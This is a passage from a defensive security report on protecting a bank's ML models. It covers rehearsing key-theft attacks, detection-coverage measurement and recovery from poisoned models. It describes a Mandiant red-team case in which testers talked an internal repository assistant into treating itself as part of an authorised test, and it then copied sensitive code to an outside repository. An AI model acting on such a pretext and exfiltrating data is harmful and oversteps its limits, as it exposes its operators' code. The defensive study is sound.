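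These scenarios start with text sent to a chatbot, so they don't cover a combined chain that begins with a stolen storage key. The bank can build a simple rehearsal of that chain itself on a test copy of its system. A tester uses a data scientist's key to replace the model with an older, harmless version and restarts the endpoint. The bank records whether the storage blocks the write, whether the endpoint rejects the file, and how long an alarm takes to reach someone who understands the classifier. If a control stops the attack early, the testers should switch it off and continue, so that they can test the later alarms too.

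Exercises should also cover attacks that go through a model to the infrastructure. Help Net Security describes a Mandiant test of this kind against an internal assistant that managed code repositories. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside repository. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code there. Because the company allowed traffic to GitHub, its list of approved websites didn't stop the transfer. If such code includes a model's training files, the copy could help an attacker study the model.

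### Why a filled-in matrix doesn't prove coverage

Security teams often colour a technique green on the ATT&CK matrix if they have a detection rule for it. Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined rule sets from three commercial suppliers and a public collection in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), because it was unclear whether such coverage is a useful measure of security.

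A single technique can be carried out in several ways, which *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls implementations. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task on Windows from the command line, through PowerShell or by editing the Registry, and each leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage of the technique is 2/8, even though the technique's cell in the matrix is green.

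The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applies this idea to 144 detection rules for Windows security logs, written in Sigma, an open format that works with many security products. The study found that the techniques listed beside the rules don't show how much the rules detect or how well. In a follow-up on the hacking group Volt Typhoon's behaviour, the Center found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in coverage of the ways attackers implement them.

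The same problem affects the bank's model file. Suppose an intruder could change the classifier with the notebook's key, through the old backup job, through the release pipeline, or by editing the copy on the serving machine. An alarm for writes by any account other than the release pipeline would detect the first two, so the bank's coverage would be 2/4. A rule that only covers programs on office computers might detect none of them, but the bank could still colour Stored Data Manipulation green.

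A count of implementations doesn't show whether an intruder could easily avoid a rule, so Feffer also rates each rule's robustness (how hard it is to evade) and precision (how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity). One of Hawkins's searches looks for the name of IBM's attack tool in MLflow's logs. It is precise, since ordinary requests would rarely contain that name, but an attacker could evade it by changing the name.

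The Center's Detection Coverage Calculator automates these ratings for Sigma rules. Its detailed log data cover Windows, so a bank would still have to assess its cloud storage and model registry by hand. The fraction also gives every implementation the same weight, although attackers may use one far more often than the rest. Rehearsing the most likely route would probably help the bank more than raising the fraction.

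### Recovery when the date of tampering is unknown

Restoring the servers after a break-in may leave the altered model in place. A rebuilt serving machine fetches its model from the same bucket and loads whatever file is there. If the bank restores the bucket from a backup made after the tampering, it brings back the altered file. Retraining doesn't help if the training data are still poisoned.

The bank therefore has to work out which parts it can still trust. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article on responding to such incidents, warns that an attacker may have poisoned the data weeks or months before anyone notices strange behaviour. It also says system logs and file checks are of little help. That is too pessimistic for combined chains, because an intruder who overwrites a file in cloud storage can leave a record there if the bank logged such events and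 kept the logs.

Suppose the bank discovers the fraud in August and still has the models it trained in January, April and July. Investigators can verify the training data up to 1 March and the training code up to 15 May. The April model is suspect, because somebody may have altered the data in March. The January model is the newest the bank can restore, as long as its file matches a hash that the intruder couldn't have changed. That model may miss recent kinds of fraud, so people will need to check more payments until a new one is ready.

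To rebuild safely, the bank first cancels the exposed credentials and rebuilds the training and release pipelines, because an intruder who still controls them can alter the next model as well. It then restores the verified data, adds newer data only after checking it, trains a new model and signs it with a new key. It also has to check the blocking threshold and replace any other models it built from a suspect one. A company with an assistant has to restore the system prompt and rebuild the retrieval store's index from checked documents, since the index may still contain the false text.

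Investigators should save a copy of the altered file before deleting it. They can then run past payments through the altered model and a clean one to find the payments on which the two disagree, which may show whom the intruder wanted to help. Some disagreements will be unrelated to the tampering, because two models trained at different times never agree completely. The bank also has to review the decisions it made while a suspect model was in use.

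Outside help is easier to arrange before an incident. Legal 500 recommends lining up machine-learning specialists as well as ordinary forensic investigators, and having contracts that require AI suppliers to cooperate. It also notes that breach-reporting laws usually apply when somebody obtains personal data, so it may be unclear whether a company has to report an altered model.

If the intruder only copied the model, the bank has no altered file to replace and can't take the copy back. A new model trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so inputs designed to fool the old one could still work. The bank should test the new model on such inputs before assuming that the stolen copy is useless.
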